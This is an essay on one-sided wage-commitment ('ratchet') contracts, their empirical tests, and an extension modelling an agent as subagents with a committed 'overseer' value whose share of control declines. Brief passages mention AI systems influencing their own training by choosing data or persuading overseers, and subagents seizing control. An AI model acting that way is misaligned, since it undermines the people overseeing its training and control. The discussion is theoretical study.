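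If the ratchet holds, real wages should move only when unemployment falls below its previous minimum. For male heads of household between 1974 and 1991, the coefficient in such periods was about −0.026, so a one-point fall in unemployment raised real wages by about 2.6 per cent. The coefficient was small and statistically insignificant when unemployment was rising, and also when it was falling but still above its previous minimum (−0.0076). These results are close to what the theory predicts, although an insignificant estimate does not show that wages stood still.

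The evidence from other countries is more mixed. McDonald and Worswick (1999), in *Wages, Implicit Contracts and the Business Cycle*, obtained estimates similar to the American ones from eleven Canadian surveys between 1981 and 1992. The effect was strongest for young men and men near retirement, whereas in Grant's data it was clearest for older men. In Britain, Devereux and Hart (2007), in *The Spot Market Matters*, confirmed that the lowest unemployment rate matters but found a larger role for the current rate.

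Macis (2006) used records that link Italian manufacturing workers to their employers to test whether firms can leave too. If firms can leave, wages should also depend on the highest unemployment rate since the worker joined, because firms are most likely to force a cut when unemployment is at its highest. Macis found that the initial, lowest and highest rates all mattered. In the American data, Grant found that the effect of the highest rate disappeared with controls for year and tenure. In Britain, the effect was insignificant or mostly had the wrong sign.

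A second Italian test used the timing of wage changes. A worker who has just had a raise is presumably at her floor, so she should get another raise if the labour market improves slightly and keep the same wage if it worsens slightly. Macis found both patterns. By the same logic, a firm that has just cut a wage should cut it again if unemployment rises a little more, but Macis found no such cuts. The evidence that workers' constraints bind is therefore stronger than the evidence that firms' constraints do.

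### Using starting wages instead of unemployment

Unemployment is a poor guide to outside offers when wages have a long-term trend. Green and Townsend (2008), in *Understanding the Wage Patterns of Canadian Less Skilled Workers*, studied men with a high-school education or less. By 1997, median real pay for newly hired men who had attended or finished high school was 26 per cent below its 1981 level. A man hired in the early 1980s could therefore still earn more than a new hire in the late 1990s, and would then have no reason to ask for a raise even though unemployment was much lower.

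Green and Townsend replaced unemployment with the entry wage, the amount that new workers earn. For each worker they calculated two numbers. *Ratchet* is the largest rise in the entry wage since she joined, or zero if it has never exceeded its starting level. *Below* is the distance between today's entry wage and the highest one since she joined, written as a negative number. Her wage is then

$$w=x_0+a\cdot\text{Ratchet}+b\cdot\text{Below},$$

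where $x_0$ is the entry wage in the year she joined. If neither side can commit, $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If both can, they are both 0. If only the firm can, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.

Applied to the five floor wages used earlier to illustrate the ratchet, the formula gives the following wages for a worker who joins in year 1:

| Year | Entry wage | Ratchet | Below | Wage if both can commit | Wage if only the firm can | Wage if neither can |
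|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | −2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | −3 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Green and Townsend conclude that one-sided commitment fits the Canadian data reasonably well, even after allowing for the decline of unions and changes in industry. Pay rose faster with time in the job for men who started after 1997, when entry wages were recovering, but not for those who started in the 1980s, when entry wages were relatively high. Men with more than 20 years in the same job saw their real wages rise until 1997, while newcomers' pay fell sharply.

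Hours of work provide a less direct test. Under the theory, a worker with a strong bargaining position has a higher hourly wage and works fewer hours than an equally productive colleague. In a 1995 paper, Beaudry and DiNardo compared American men who had started their jobs in different years and found this negative relationship between wages and hours. But Thomas and Worrall caution that a spot market could produce it too, if people choose to work less when they are better paid.

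### Do better jobs explain the pattern?

The most serious objection is that a good labour market may change which jobs survive without changing what any of them pays. Hagedorn and Manovskii (2013), in *Job Selection and Wages over the Business Cycle*, develop a model in which wages depend only on current conditions and on how well the worker suits the job. In a strong market, a worker gets many outside offers and leaves if one suits her better. If she stays, her job was probably a good match from the start.

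An invented example shows how this can look like a ratchet. Suppose half of all jobs are good matches that pay 100 and half are poor ones that pay 80, and these wages never change. Each outside offer is equally likely to be good or poor, and workers in poor matches leave when they get a good offer. The average wage is 90 among workers who have had no offers, 93.3 among those who have stayed through one offer, and 97.8 among those who have stayed through three. Nobody who stayed got a raise, but an economist would find that workers who had kept their jobs through a strong market earned more.

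Hagedorn and Manovskii constructed measures of match quality and added them to the wage regressions. Past labour-market conditions then no longer predicted current wages. Their earlier conference paper, *Wages over the Business Cycle*, reports the same result for the Panel Study and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth.

*Real Wage Growth over the Business Cycle* (Bellou and Kaymak, 2011) studies wage changes among people who stayed in the same job. If match quality doesn't change during a job, a good match raises pay in both years and cancels out of the difference, so it doesn't need to be measured. The conditions when a worker was hired should then have no effect on her raises in a spot market, but should affect them under a ratchet. For example, if two workers earn 10 and 12 and the ratchet's floor rises to 13, the first gets a raise of 3 and the second a raise of 1.

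Bellou and Kaymak found that workers who started in recessions got larger raises in expansions, while the change in current unemployment had no significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with a spot market. It doesn't fully support one-sided commitment either, because those workers also had smaller pay cuts in downturns, and a committed firm in the simple model would never cut pay. Bellou and Kaymak interpret their results as evidence that neither side can fully commit. In their preferred estimates, about 80 per cent of the initial differences between workers disappear within three years.

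Match quality might also affect how fast a worker's pay grows, and then it would not cancel out. Bellou and Kaymak allowed for this by using workers with several recorded wages in the same job. The effect of past conditions became stronger but less persistent.

The dispute has since moved to whether jobs are better matches in good times. Bellou and Kaymak (2021), in *The Cyclical Behavior of Job Quality and Real Wage Growth*, find that average job quality does not rise in booms and may fall, partly because layoffs in recessions eliminate poor matches. Jungerman (2022), in *Average Match Quality over the Business Cycle*, finds that average match quality does rise in booms, because in recessions workers have fewer chances to move to better jobs and firms hire more people from unemployment.

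Researchers also disagree about how much new workers' pay varies. Under one-sided commitment, it should vary more than existing workers' pay, because starting wages follow the market up and down. Gertler, Huckfeldt and Trigari (2020), in *Unemployment Fluctuations, Match Quality, and the Wage Cyclicality of New Hires*, find no such difference once they control for the kinds of jobs people get in booms. But Figueiredo (2022), in *Wage Cyclicality and Labor Market Sorting*, finds that changes in how well workers' skills fit their jobs cannot fully explain why job switchers' pay varies so much. Among workers who stay, Figueiredo finds that pay follows the business cycle in poor matches but not in good ones. The ratchet rule alone does not predict this difference, but the difference could arise if overqualified workers get attractive outside offers more easily.

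The wage growth of stayers seems to be the best evidence that past conditions affect pay directly, because it doesn't depend on a proxy for match quality. But it doesn't explain why firms and workers would make such agreements.

### Sticky wages without insurance

Wages can behave much the same way even if workers don't mind risk. MacLeod and Malcomson (1993) explain this by the *hold-up problem*, where one side can demand better terms after the other has invested in the relationship, and so take part of the return.

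Suppose a firm trains a worker, who then produces 100 there but could earn only 80 elsewhere. If they renegotiated her wage every year, she could demand part of the extra 20, and the firm might then decide not to train her. They can avoid this by fixing her wage at 85 and changing it only when both agree. If another firm later offers her 90, she can credibly threaten to leave, and her employer matches the offer. If the offer then disappears, her wage stays at 90. The firm would like to pay less, but she knows it would rather pay her 90 than lose her.

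This looks like the ratchet rule, although nobody has provided insurance. If the worker's output falls to 87, however, the firm would rather let her go than pay 90, so both may agree to a cut. Her wage therefore behaves as it would in an insurance contract that either side can leave. Thomas and Worrall acknowledge that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. They add that hold-up, unlike insurance, can explain why contracts fix wages in money terms. They also note that Rudanko's model of contracts and unemployment fits American data better as workers' risk aversion approaches zero, which may favour the hold-up explanation.

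Both explanations are less convincing if people have a lot to lose by leaving. Elsby, Gottfries and colleagues (2024), in *Wage Adjustment in Efficient Long-Term Employment Relationships*, find that wages in their model change far too rarely if they change only when someone would otherwise leave. Their model therefore lets either side force a new bargain, at some risk of ending the relationship. Wages then change when one side's share of the gains is far enough from what the two originally intended. The model produces many years with no change in pay and more raises than cuts, as in real data, even though its workers are indifferent to risk.

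In an earlier version of the paper, Elsby, Gottfries and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why raises outnumber cuts. Workers become more productive as they gain experience in the job. Workers and firms often separate when pay would otherwise fall. And firms can respond to an outside offer with a one-off bonus, so they don't have to raise the regular wage and cut it later. In the model, the frequency of cuts in base pay rises from around 5 per cent to 15 per cent if firms can't pay bonuses.

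Testing for the entry premium is one way to distinguish insurance from hold-up, because the hold-up argument doesn't require firms to pay new workers less than they produce. *Are Starting Wages Reduced by an Insurance Premium for Preventing Wage Decline?*, by Hartog and Raposo, tests whether starting wages include the deduction that Harris and Holmstrom's model predicts. Finding no premium would count against the competitive insurance model, but it wouldn't refute the ratchet itself, because a firm that profits from its workers for other reasons could use that profit to fund the guarantee.

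### Dismissal instead of a pay cut

Most of these tests use the wages of people who kept their jobs. A firm that never cuts pay but dismisses workers in bad years protects them much less than these wages suggest. In the simplest one-sided model, the firm has also promised not to dismiss anyone, but real firms often make no such promise.

*Endogenous Wage Rigidity and Layoffs* (Zaloilo, 2025) studies firms that can commit to a plan for wages and layoffs, while workers remain free to leave. Only the firm knows which workers are good matches, and it pays everyone on the same contract the same wage. When business worsens, it dismisses the poor matches. The remaining workers are more productive on average, so the firm has more reason to keep them and less reason to cut their pay. Layoffs therefore partly explain stable wages in this model, whereas the usual explanation is that firms dismiss people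 because they cannot cut wages.

French data from 2009 to 2019 fit this account. A fall in productivity, scaled to 100 per cent, reduced the wages of workers who stayed by 1.7 per cent in the firms with the fewest layoffs, while wages rose by 0.2 per cent in the firms with the most. Each year, between 5 and 11 per cent of workers with less than two years in the job were laid off, compared with 2 per cent of those with four to five years. But after the same fall in productivity, wages rose by 0.8 per cent for workers in their first year and fell by 2.4 per cent for more senior ones.

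The simple ratchet rule does not allow the pay cuts for senior workers. Zaloilo's model does, even though the firm is committed, because its workers search for other jobs while employed. Higher pay makes them less likely to leave, so the firm wants to pay more when they are productive and less when they aren't. The contract balances this against workers' wish for a steady income. It also includes severance pay that increases with time in the job, which partly insures them against dismissal.

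Surveys suggest that firms do not see pay cuts and layoffs as interchangeable. Zaloilo cites a survey by Bertheau and colleagues (2025) in which firms' most common reason for preferring layoffs was better control over who left. Davis and Krolikowski (2025) found that many unemployed people had been open to substantial pay cuts, but their employers had rarely discussed cuts before dismissing them.

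### Which predictions hold up?

The evidence best supports the prediction that past labour markets affect current pay, and that raises come mainly when the market becomes better than at any time since the worker joined. Hagedorn and Manovskii's objection weakens the original evidence from wage levels, but it explains less easily why workers who started in recessions later get larger raises. Evidence, especially from Britain, gives less support to the claim that current unemployment doesn't matter at all. The claim that wages never fall is also less well supported.

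The theory's explanation for why wages behave this way has less support. Hold-up can produce a similar pattern without insurance, and Thomas and Worrall consider the difficulty of ruling it out a weakness of the empirical tests. The French evidence also suggests that firms' commitments often don't include keeping people employed. The evidence on real wages therefore supports a weak form of the ratchet more strongly than the full contract, in which a committed firm insures its workers.

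## Can one part of an agent play the committed firm?

Courts and its reputation among job applicants hold a firm to its promises. A single agent contains neither courts nor applicants, so something else must hold one of its parts to its promises if that part is to play the firm. Several writers have modelled an agent as a collection of parts, and they disagree about whether any part can bind itself. None of them uses one-sided wage contracts, so any comparison with the firm is an inference from their work.

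### A committee in which everyone has a veto

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) starts with an agent that would swap a mushroom or pepperoni pizza for one with both toppings, but would never swap mushroom for pepperoni or the reverse. Its preferences are incomplete because it neither prefers one of the two nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would be willing to switch.

A committee that must agree unanimously behaves the same way. Suppose one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and each vetoes any change that would make it worse off. Wentworth argues that for any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, there is a committee of this kind that represents them.

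This committee resembles the wage contract in that its choices can depend on its past, although no member promises anything. In Wentworth's main example, a financial market, past trades determine how much wealth each trader has now, which affects what the market as a whole will buy. The worker's weight also depends on the past, but the firm has agreed to raise it when necessary, whereas Wentworth's traders never redistribute wealth among themselves, because somebody would lose.

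### Where the members need a binding contract

Four years later, Wentworth decided that such a committee wouldn't last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that its members could all do better by giving up some of their vetoes in exchange for others. Their example has two members, John and David, with these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
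| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose that every evening John and David receive a mushroom or an anchovy pizza with equal probability. They may swap mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni. Without a contract, John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so the average utility is 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If both give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy or pepperoni, and the averages rise to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

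But when the evening comes, the one who is supposed to give way prefers to use his veto. If the pizza is mushroom, John gets 2 by using his veto and 1 by keeping his promise. If it is anchovy, David gets 3 by using his veto and 2 by keeping his promise.

If they meet for only one evening, both have to be bound. If only David is bound, John still vetoes anchovy, so they eat mushroom or pepperoni and David's average falls to 1.5. He would be better off with no contract. One-sided commitment fails here because nothing happens afterwards that could reward the uncommitted party for giving way. A firm cannot insure a worker for the same reason when there is only one date of work.

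If they meet every evening, David's commitment can make both better off. Let both have a discount factor of 0.6, and suppose first that neither can commit, but each will stop giving way if the other ever uses a veto. Giving way means losing 1 now to preserve future gains worth only 0.75, so the agreement collapses. Now suppose David can make a binding promise: once John has given way, David will give way on every later evening and ask for nothing more. John then loses 1 at first but secures future gains worth 1.5, while David gains 2 at once and gives up 0.75 later. From the second evening on, however, David only loses by keeping his word, like a firm that has already collected its entry premium.

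Sometimes the members also have to honour a lottery. If anchovy pizzas arrived twice as often as mushroom ones, David would have to give way too often to gain from the exchange. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing a random number when the contract is signed, which here would give David a one-half probability of losing his veto. If David keeps it, John has to give way and gets nothing in return, so John would like to cancel the contract.

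Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and treat contracts, precommitment and self-modification as more or less interchangeable. They add that a designer, evolution or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training) might shape the members' preferences beforehand. If training made John like anchovy, for example, he would not want to veto it, so no promise would be needed. But the contract theory is about members who keep their original preferences.

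In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo (2024) asks what could make such agreements binding. Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. A simple goal that gained influence early may keep it even after other goals have become much more sophisticated. However, a later version of the agent may be under great pressure to break a burdensome commitment that an earlier version made when it knew less.

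Ngo's tentative answer is self-trust. If an agent breaks the commitments its past self made, it has less reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This seems a reasonable motive, but it would apply to every part of the agent, so it doesn't explain why one part could commit and the others couldn't.

Another of Ngo's examples is less symmetrical, because one subagent has outside help that the others lack. A subagent that shares human aims might gain influence because it could warn people about the other subagents, even if it never did. This threat strengthens its bargaining position but doesn't make it any more committed. People would presumably use a warning to restrain the other subagents, and would have little reason to make the informer keep its promises to them.

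### Selves that take turns

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes people who behave as if two selves took turns being in command. One wants never to smoke, and the other wants a cigarette whenever it is in charge. No manager weighs their interests, and they can hardly negotiate because they are never present at the same time. Schelling imagines each appointing a lawyer to reach a bargain on its behalf, though the bargain might still be unenforceable.

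A promise to oneself isn't binding, because the person who receives a promise can always release the one who made it, and here they are the same person. Schelling points out that American law doesn't let someone who checks into a weight-loss clinic authorise it to hold her there after she asks to leave. She can bind herself by joining the army, but only because the army has its own interest in keeping her.

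So people turn to physical constraints and to other people. They take a drug that makes alcohol nauseating, have their jaws wired shut or ask a friend to keep their cigarettes. These measures restrict what the other self can do, but they don't hold the self that arranged them to any promise. Similarly, a firm that locked its gates would keep its workers in without becoming any more committed to paying them.

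The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people can make self-enforcing agreements over time without a separate faculty of will. The agreements work through self-prediction, because someone who gives in today learns that she will probably give in tomorrow too. In Ainslie's theory, people discount hyperbolically, so the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently afterwards.

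As an invented example, let a reward that is $D$ days away be worth $1/(1+D)$ of its full value. Giving in yields 5 today, and resisting yields 8 tomorrow, which is worth only 4 today, so she gives in. If she expects today's choice to settle the next four days' choices too, she compares

$$5+\tfrac52+\tfrac53+\tfrac54+\tfrac55\approx 11.4\quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac82+\tfrac83+\tfrac84+\tfrac85+\tfrac86\approx 11.6,$$

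and resists. The whole series is now at stake in each choice. This is much like a firm protecting its reputation, except that the audience is the person's own future self. It is a real source of commitment, but no particular part of her provides it, and a single lapse can end it.

### A planner who outlasts the doers

The closest counterpart to a firm in the older literature is the far-sighted planner in Thaler and Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted this model among the contributions for which Thaler received the economics prize.

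In a draft of the paper, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) model a person as one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. Each doer decides how much to spend in its own period and cares only about that period. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers but cannot spend anything itself. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and leave its successors with nothing.

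The planner has two ways to prevent this. It can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays out a fixed amount each period. Or it can make the doers feel guilty about spending, which reduces their spending but also their enjoyment. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner with a loan officer. The owner can make the officer follow a scoring formula, or leave decisions to the officer's judgement and check a sample of them.

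The planner lasts for the person's whole life, and it can use an annuity to bind itself as well as the doers. But it has nobody to make a long-term contract with, because each doer lives for only one period and places no value on later rewards. Even a worker gets no insurance if she is impatient enough, and a doer is as impatient as possible, with a discount factor of zero. Shefrin and Thaler's own examples bring rewards forward instead of backloading them. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a large bonus payable as soon as they graduated, because the benefits of a degree were too far off to motivate them.

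The contract theory applies only if the uncommitted parts last and care about what they will get later. That is plausible for a lasting aim, such as a wish to finish a degree, but much less plausible for a craving.

### Being unable to change and keeping a promise

An overseer value that training has fixed in place looks like a better candidate than any of these. AI companies do try to instil values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, and contrasts guiding a model with clear rules and guiding it by cultivating good values. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

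The developer could change such a value even if the model's other parts couldn't. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expects the constitution to evolve, and Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make it hard to amend. Any promise that rests on the value is therefore only as reliable as the developer's willingness to leave it alone. The model's other parts might also be able to change the value. Ngo suggests that AI systems may come to influence their own training, for instance by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge.

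Even if nothing can change the value, that doesn't make it a committed party. Suppose an overseer value needs the cooperation of another subagent, which usually cooperates in return for 10 per cent of the agent's time but can occasionally demand 30. A committed overseer that had promised 30 per cent would keep giving it after the pressure had passed. An overseer that merely had fixed preferences would go back to 10 per cent as soon as it could, because that would serve those preferences best, and the fact that they were fixed would only make the cut easier to predict.

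The firm's tastes are constant too, since it always wants more profit, but it is committed because it cannot cut wages to increase that profit. A subagent would be committed in the same way if it were disposed to honour past agreements even when they no longer served its aims. Training might also instil this disposition, perhaps as a simple rule against ever reducing another part's share. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest that subagents whose values change over time may have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences.

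A part can also keep its promises without being fixed, just as a firm that could break its word at any time chooses not to, to protect its reputation. The contract theory requires promise-keeping, and a trained-in value might be fixed without keeping promises.

Being unable to change can even do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If each does this before it can check what the other has done, the successors end up in conflict because neither can back down. The group also warns against forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not make a change that might prevent further damage. Schelling raises a similar problem for people. Someone who has arranged to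 lose money if she smokes may later learn that she is terminally ill and might as well smoke.

The other subagents must also be able to tell that the overseer is committed, or they have no reason to accept less now in return for protection later. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI could make its commitments credible by delegating to subagents (separate systems that it deploys) bound to instructions that others can audit. It is unknown whether the parts of one neural network could inspect each other this way, so applying the contract model to them requires assuming that they can.

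### What the other parts could do instead

A worker's outside option is another job, but a subagent cannot move to another agent, so its fallback must be something it can do within its current agent. It could refuse to cooperate, as Wentworth's committee members do, or seize control for a time. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, observes that the wayward self needs only occasional control to spoil the other self's plans.

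The value of a brief seizure depends mostly on what follows it. Suppose a subagent's utility is the square root of its percentage share of the agent's time, and its discount factor is 0.9. If it takes full control for one period and gets nothing afterwards, its fallback is worth 10, the same as a permanent share of 1 per cent. If it could keep 25 per cent after the seizure, its fallback would be worth 55, and the overseer would have to offer a permanent share of about 30 per cent to keep it in the agreement.

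This limits what Schelling's point implies. One night of drinking may undo months of abstinence, but in the contract theory the floor depends on what the drinking self gains, not on how much damage it does. The damage matters only if the drinking self can use it as a threat in a negotiation, and a self that thinks only of tonight is unlikely to negotiate.

It is therefore plausible that some subagents have fallbacks. The theory also needs those fallbacks to get better and worse over time. Otherwise a single constant share would keep every subagent in the agreement, and nothing would ever force a raise. A subagent's fallback might improve when the agent is tired, or when a new situation makes the subagent's skills indispensable. The overseer must also be able to withhold the agreed share from a subagent that defects. If it can't, the subagent can take both its fallback and the share.

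### A record and something to divide

The agent needs a record of what the overseer owes. Under the ratchet rule this is a single number, the highest floor so far, which a person could probably remember, at least roughly. An AI system that began each task with no memory of earlier ones would need to store it externally. In either case, the record has to be protected from any subagent that could increase its own reward by changing the number.

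The parts also need something to divide, such as time, money or attention. When they disagree about something harder to share, such as a pizza's toppings, they can take turns or draw lots. This works less well when one part cares about what happens during the other's turn. Schelling's non-smoking self, for example, wants no smoking no matter which self is in control, so a larger share of the day does little to compensate it if the other self still smokes during the rest.

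The assumption that the uncommitted parts dislike variation looks more like a modelling convenience than the other requirements do. It seems reasonable for a worker's income, and Shefrin and Thaler assume the same about their doers' spending, but it is less clear why a subagent should dislike variation in its control. A subagent might have a steady half of the agent's time, or full control one week and none the next. If utility is the square root of its percentage share, the steady half is worth 7.1 a week and the alternating pattern averages 5. If utility is proportional to the share, the two are equally good. A subagent that needs long uninterrupted stretches to write a thesis may well prefer to alternate. If a subagent doesn't dislike variation, rewards could still be worth delaying to secure cooperation, since Ray's argument for backloading works for workers who are indifferent to risk,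 but the insurance argument for keeping the share steady would no longer apply.

The overseer must be able to deliver what it promises. A firm can cover a bad year from other funds or from its other workers' output, but an overseer that divides the agent's time has only that time to give. If it promises 60 per cent to one subagent and later has to promise 60 per cent to another, it will break one of those promises however committed it is.

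## What happens to a committed subagent's share over time?

Weights have no fixed total, so an overseer can promise a weight to each of two subagents even though it cannot promise each of them 60 per cent of an agent's time. When one subagent's weight rises, the other weights can stay the same while the corresponding shares shrink. The overseer can keep these promises, but its own share can then only fall.

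The example below is a derivation from the contract theory, not a published finding. It assumes that the subagents meet the theory's requirements, which is uncertain.

### Two offers, one after the other

Suppose an overseer value $O$ and two other subagents, drives $A$ and $B$, divide an agent's time. Each one's utility is the logarithm of its share. An efficient agreement chooses the shares $s_i$ that maximise

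$$\lambda_O\ln s_O+\lambda_A\ln s_A+\lambda_B\ln s_B,\qquad s_O+s_A+s_B=1.$$

A little more time for party $i$ adds $\lambda_i/s_i$ per unit to this sum. At the best division, that figure is the same for all three, so shares are proportional to weights:

$$s_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_O+\lambda_A+\lambda_B}.$$

The overseer is committed and the drives are not, so under the ratchet rule a drive's weight rises only when the drive would otherwise leave, and only by enough to make it stay. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat each outside offer as a demand for a minimum current share. If a drive demands a share $d$, its weight must rise to $d/(1-d)$ times the sum of the other two weights.

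All three start with a weight of 1 and a third of the time. Then $A$'s fallback improves, perhaps because a deadline makes its skills indispensable, and $A$ demands half of the time. The other weights add up to 2, so $A$'s weight rises to 2. Later the deadline passes and $B$ demands half. The other weights now add up to 3, so $B$'s weight rises to 3.

| Event | Weights of $O$, $A$, $B$ | Share of $O$ | Share of $A$ | Share of $B$ |
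|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $A$ demands half | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $A$'s offer lapses, $B$ demands half | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The overseer's share can only fall, because its weight is fixed and the others' weights never decrease. It doesn't recover when an offer lapses, even if no drive ever has a good offer again.

A drive's share can fall even though its weight relative to the overseer's never does. When $B$'s weight rises, $A$'s share drops from a half to a third, although $A$ still has twice the overseer's weight. If $A$ were the only drive, its share would never fall, just as a single worker's wage never falls.

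Some of the extra time $A$ receives comes from $B$, even though the overseer made the promise. If all of it had come from the overseer, the overseer would have been left with a sixth of the time and $B$ with a third. A little more time would then have added 6 per unit to the sum if it went to the overseer but only 3 if it went to $B$, so moving some of $B$'s time to the overseer would raise the sum. The two rates are equal when each has a quarter of the time.

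### Does the rule hold in published models?

Models of mutual insurance among several parties support this pattern. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, study village households that help one another through bad harvests and can stop helping at any time. With notation adapted to the overseer, their rule for updating the weights is

$$\frac{\lambda_i^{\text{new}}}{\lambda_O^{\text{new}}}=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_O}\cdot\frac{1+\phi_i}{1+\phi_O}.$$

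Here $\phi_i$ measures how tightly party $i$'s participation constraint binds, and is zero when the constraint is slack. All the households can leave, so any can have a positive $\phi$. A committed overseer has no participation constraint, so $\phi_O$ is always zero and no drive's weight can fall relative to the overseer's.

The households in this model all have the same utility function, and their aversion to proportional risks doesn't depend on how much they consume. Logarithmic utility has this property. The ratio of consumption between any two households whose constraints are slack stays constant, so their shares shrink in the same proportion when a third household has to receive more. If the overseer and the drives all had square-root utility instead, the shares in the table would be the same, but the weights would differ.

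Ligon and colleagues also point out that a household's share can fall when its constraint binds, as long as it falls by less than the shares of the unconstrained households. For example, suppose that after $A$ has received its half, both drives demand 45 per cent at the same time, leaving the overseer with 10 per cent. $A$'s weight rises from 2 to 4.5, but its share drops from 50 per cent to 45.

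The same rule applies in Marcet and Marimon's partnership model, so an overseer that is never tempted to leave never gets a larger share.

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on 106 households in three Indian villages. The model explained how consumption responded to changes in income better than one in which the households share all risk. It explained differences in how much households consumed less well, because wealthier households tended to consume less than it predicted. These results are some evidence that people share resources roughly as the model describes, but they aren't evidence about parts of a mind.

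The derivation is less reliable about the size of the raises. In the full theory, a drive compares the lifetime value of the agreement with that of its fallback, so it allows for later raises to the other drive that will shrink its own share. Suppose $A$'s fallback is worth a permanent half of the time and the discount factor is 0.9. With a probability of one half, $B$ will demand half in the next period, and no other offers will ever come. $A$ would then need about 62 per cent now, rather than half, because its share will drop to 38 per cent if $B$'s offer arrives. If $A$ expected further raises of its own, it would accept less.

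### Why a firm can protect everyone's pay

A risk-neutral firm with ample funds doesn't have to cut one worker's pay to raise another's. Suppose two workers together produce 1 per period and each starts on a wage of 1/3, which leaves the firm a profit of 1/3. When one gets an outside offer of 1/2, the firm raises her wage to match and its profit falls to 1/6. When the other gets the same offer, both earn 1/2 and the profit is zero. If one of them is later offered 0.6, the firm loses 0.1 per period and covers the loss from other funds.

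The firm absorbs every raise because an extra unit of profit is always worth the same to it. The overseer values each extra unit of time more when it has less, so an efficient agreement makes the other drive bear part of the loss, which leaves the drives less protected than the workers. After two offers, the firm keeps none of what its workers produce, while the overseer still has a sixth of the agent's time.

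The overseer is more like the small-business owner who lives on the profit, but with two employees instead of one. A raise for one employee leaves less for both the owner and the other employee.

### An overseer that can leave

Now suppose the overseer can leave too and has a fallback worth a quarter of the time. $A$'s raise reduces the overseer's share to exactly a quarter, so it stays. When $B$ demands half, the committed overseer's share would have dropped to a sixth, but this overseer would leave rather than accept that, so the agreement must keep it at a quarter. $B$ gets its half, and $A$ is left with a quarter instead of a third. $A$ accepts this if its own fallback has become bad enough.

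The overseer's weight has doubled from 1 to 2, and $B$'s has risen to 4. $A$'s weight is still 2, which was twice the overseer's weight and now equals it. In the rule of Ligon and colleagues, $\phi_O$ is now 1 instead of 0.

The difference grows if the drives keep taking turns to demand half:

| Drive that demands half | Committed overseer: shares of $O$, $A$, $B$ | Overseer that can leave: shares of $O$, $A$, $B$ |
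|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| $B$ | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| $A$ | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| $B$ | 1/10, 2/5, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

The drives gain the time that the committed overseer loses. A drive without an offer gets 1/4 of the time at first, then 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5, so the drives' shares vary less and less. If the overseer can leave, a drive without an offer always gets 1/4, and the shares depend only on whose turn it is.

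Caro Burnett and Carrasco, in *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, find a similar contrast for a different reason. In their model, two partners repeatedly choose a joint action and cannot pay each other. Each period, each partner privately learns which action she prefers. To discourage exaggeration, the best arrangement gives a partner who reports an extreme preference more influence now and less later. If both partners have an outside option, power keeps shifting between them and the starting split eventually stops mattering. If only one has an outside option, her influence rises on average until she makes every decision.

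That result is worse for a committed party than the derivation above, because the other partner takes over even though the outside option in that model never improves. Removing the outside option wouldn't prevent a takeover either, since *From Equals to Despots*, by Carrasco and Fuchs, shows that one member of a group eventually gets her way every time even when nobody can leave. In the two-partner model, an outside option on one side determines which partner takes over. So if drives could hide how much they wanted control at a given moment, a committed overseer might lose its influence even if the drives' fallbacks never changed.

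### Where the decline stops

If the drives' offers have an upper limit and the overseer can meet the highest offers of both drives at once, its share doesn't fall to zero. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the largest shares the drives ever demand. A division that gives them these shares keeps both in the agreement whatever happens later, and it leaves the overseer with

$$1-d_A-d_B.$$

The overseer's share never drops below this level unless it started lower. For example, suppose each drive demands at most 40 per cent. If they take turns, the overseer's share goes from 33 per cent to 30, 26, 23 and 22, and it approaches 20. If both demand 40 per cent at once, the overseer's share falls to 20 immediately. The shares then stay fixed, because each drive always has at least as much as it could demand.

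This agrees with published results for two parties who can both leave. Ligon and colleagues show that if some fixed set of weights would keep both parties in the agreement in every circumstance, the weights in every efficient agreement eventually settle on such a set. Kocherlakota had already found the same for two people who share risk, in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*.

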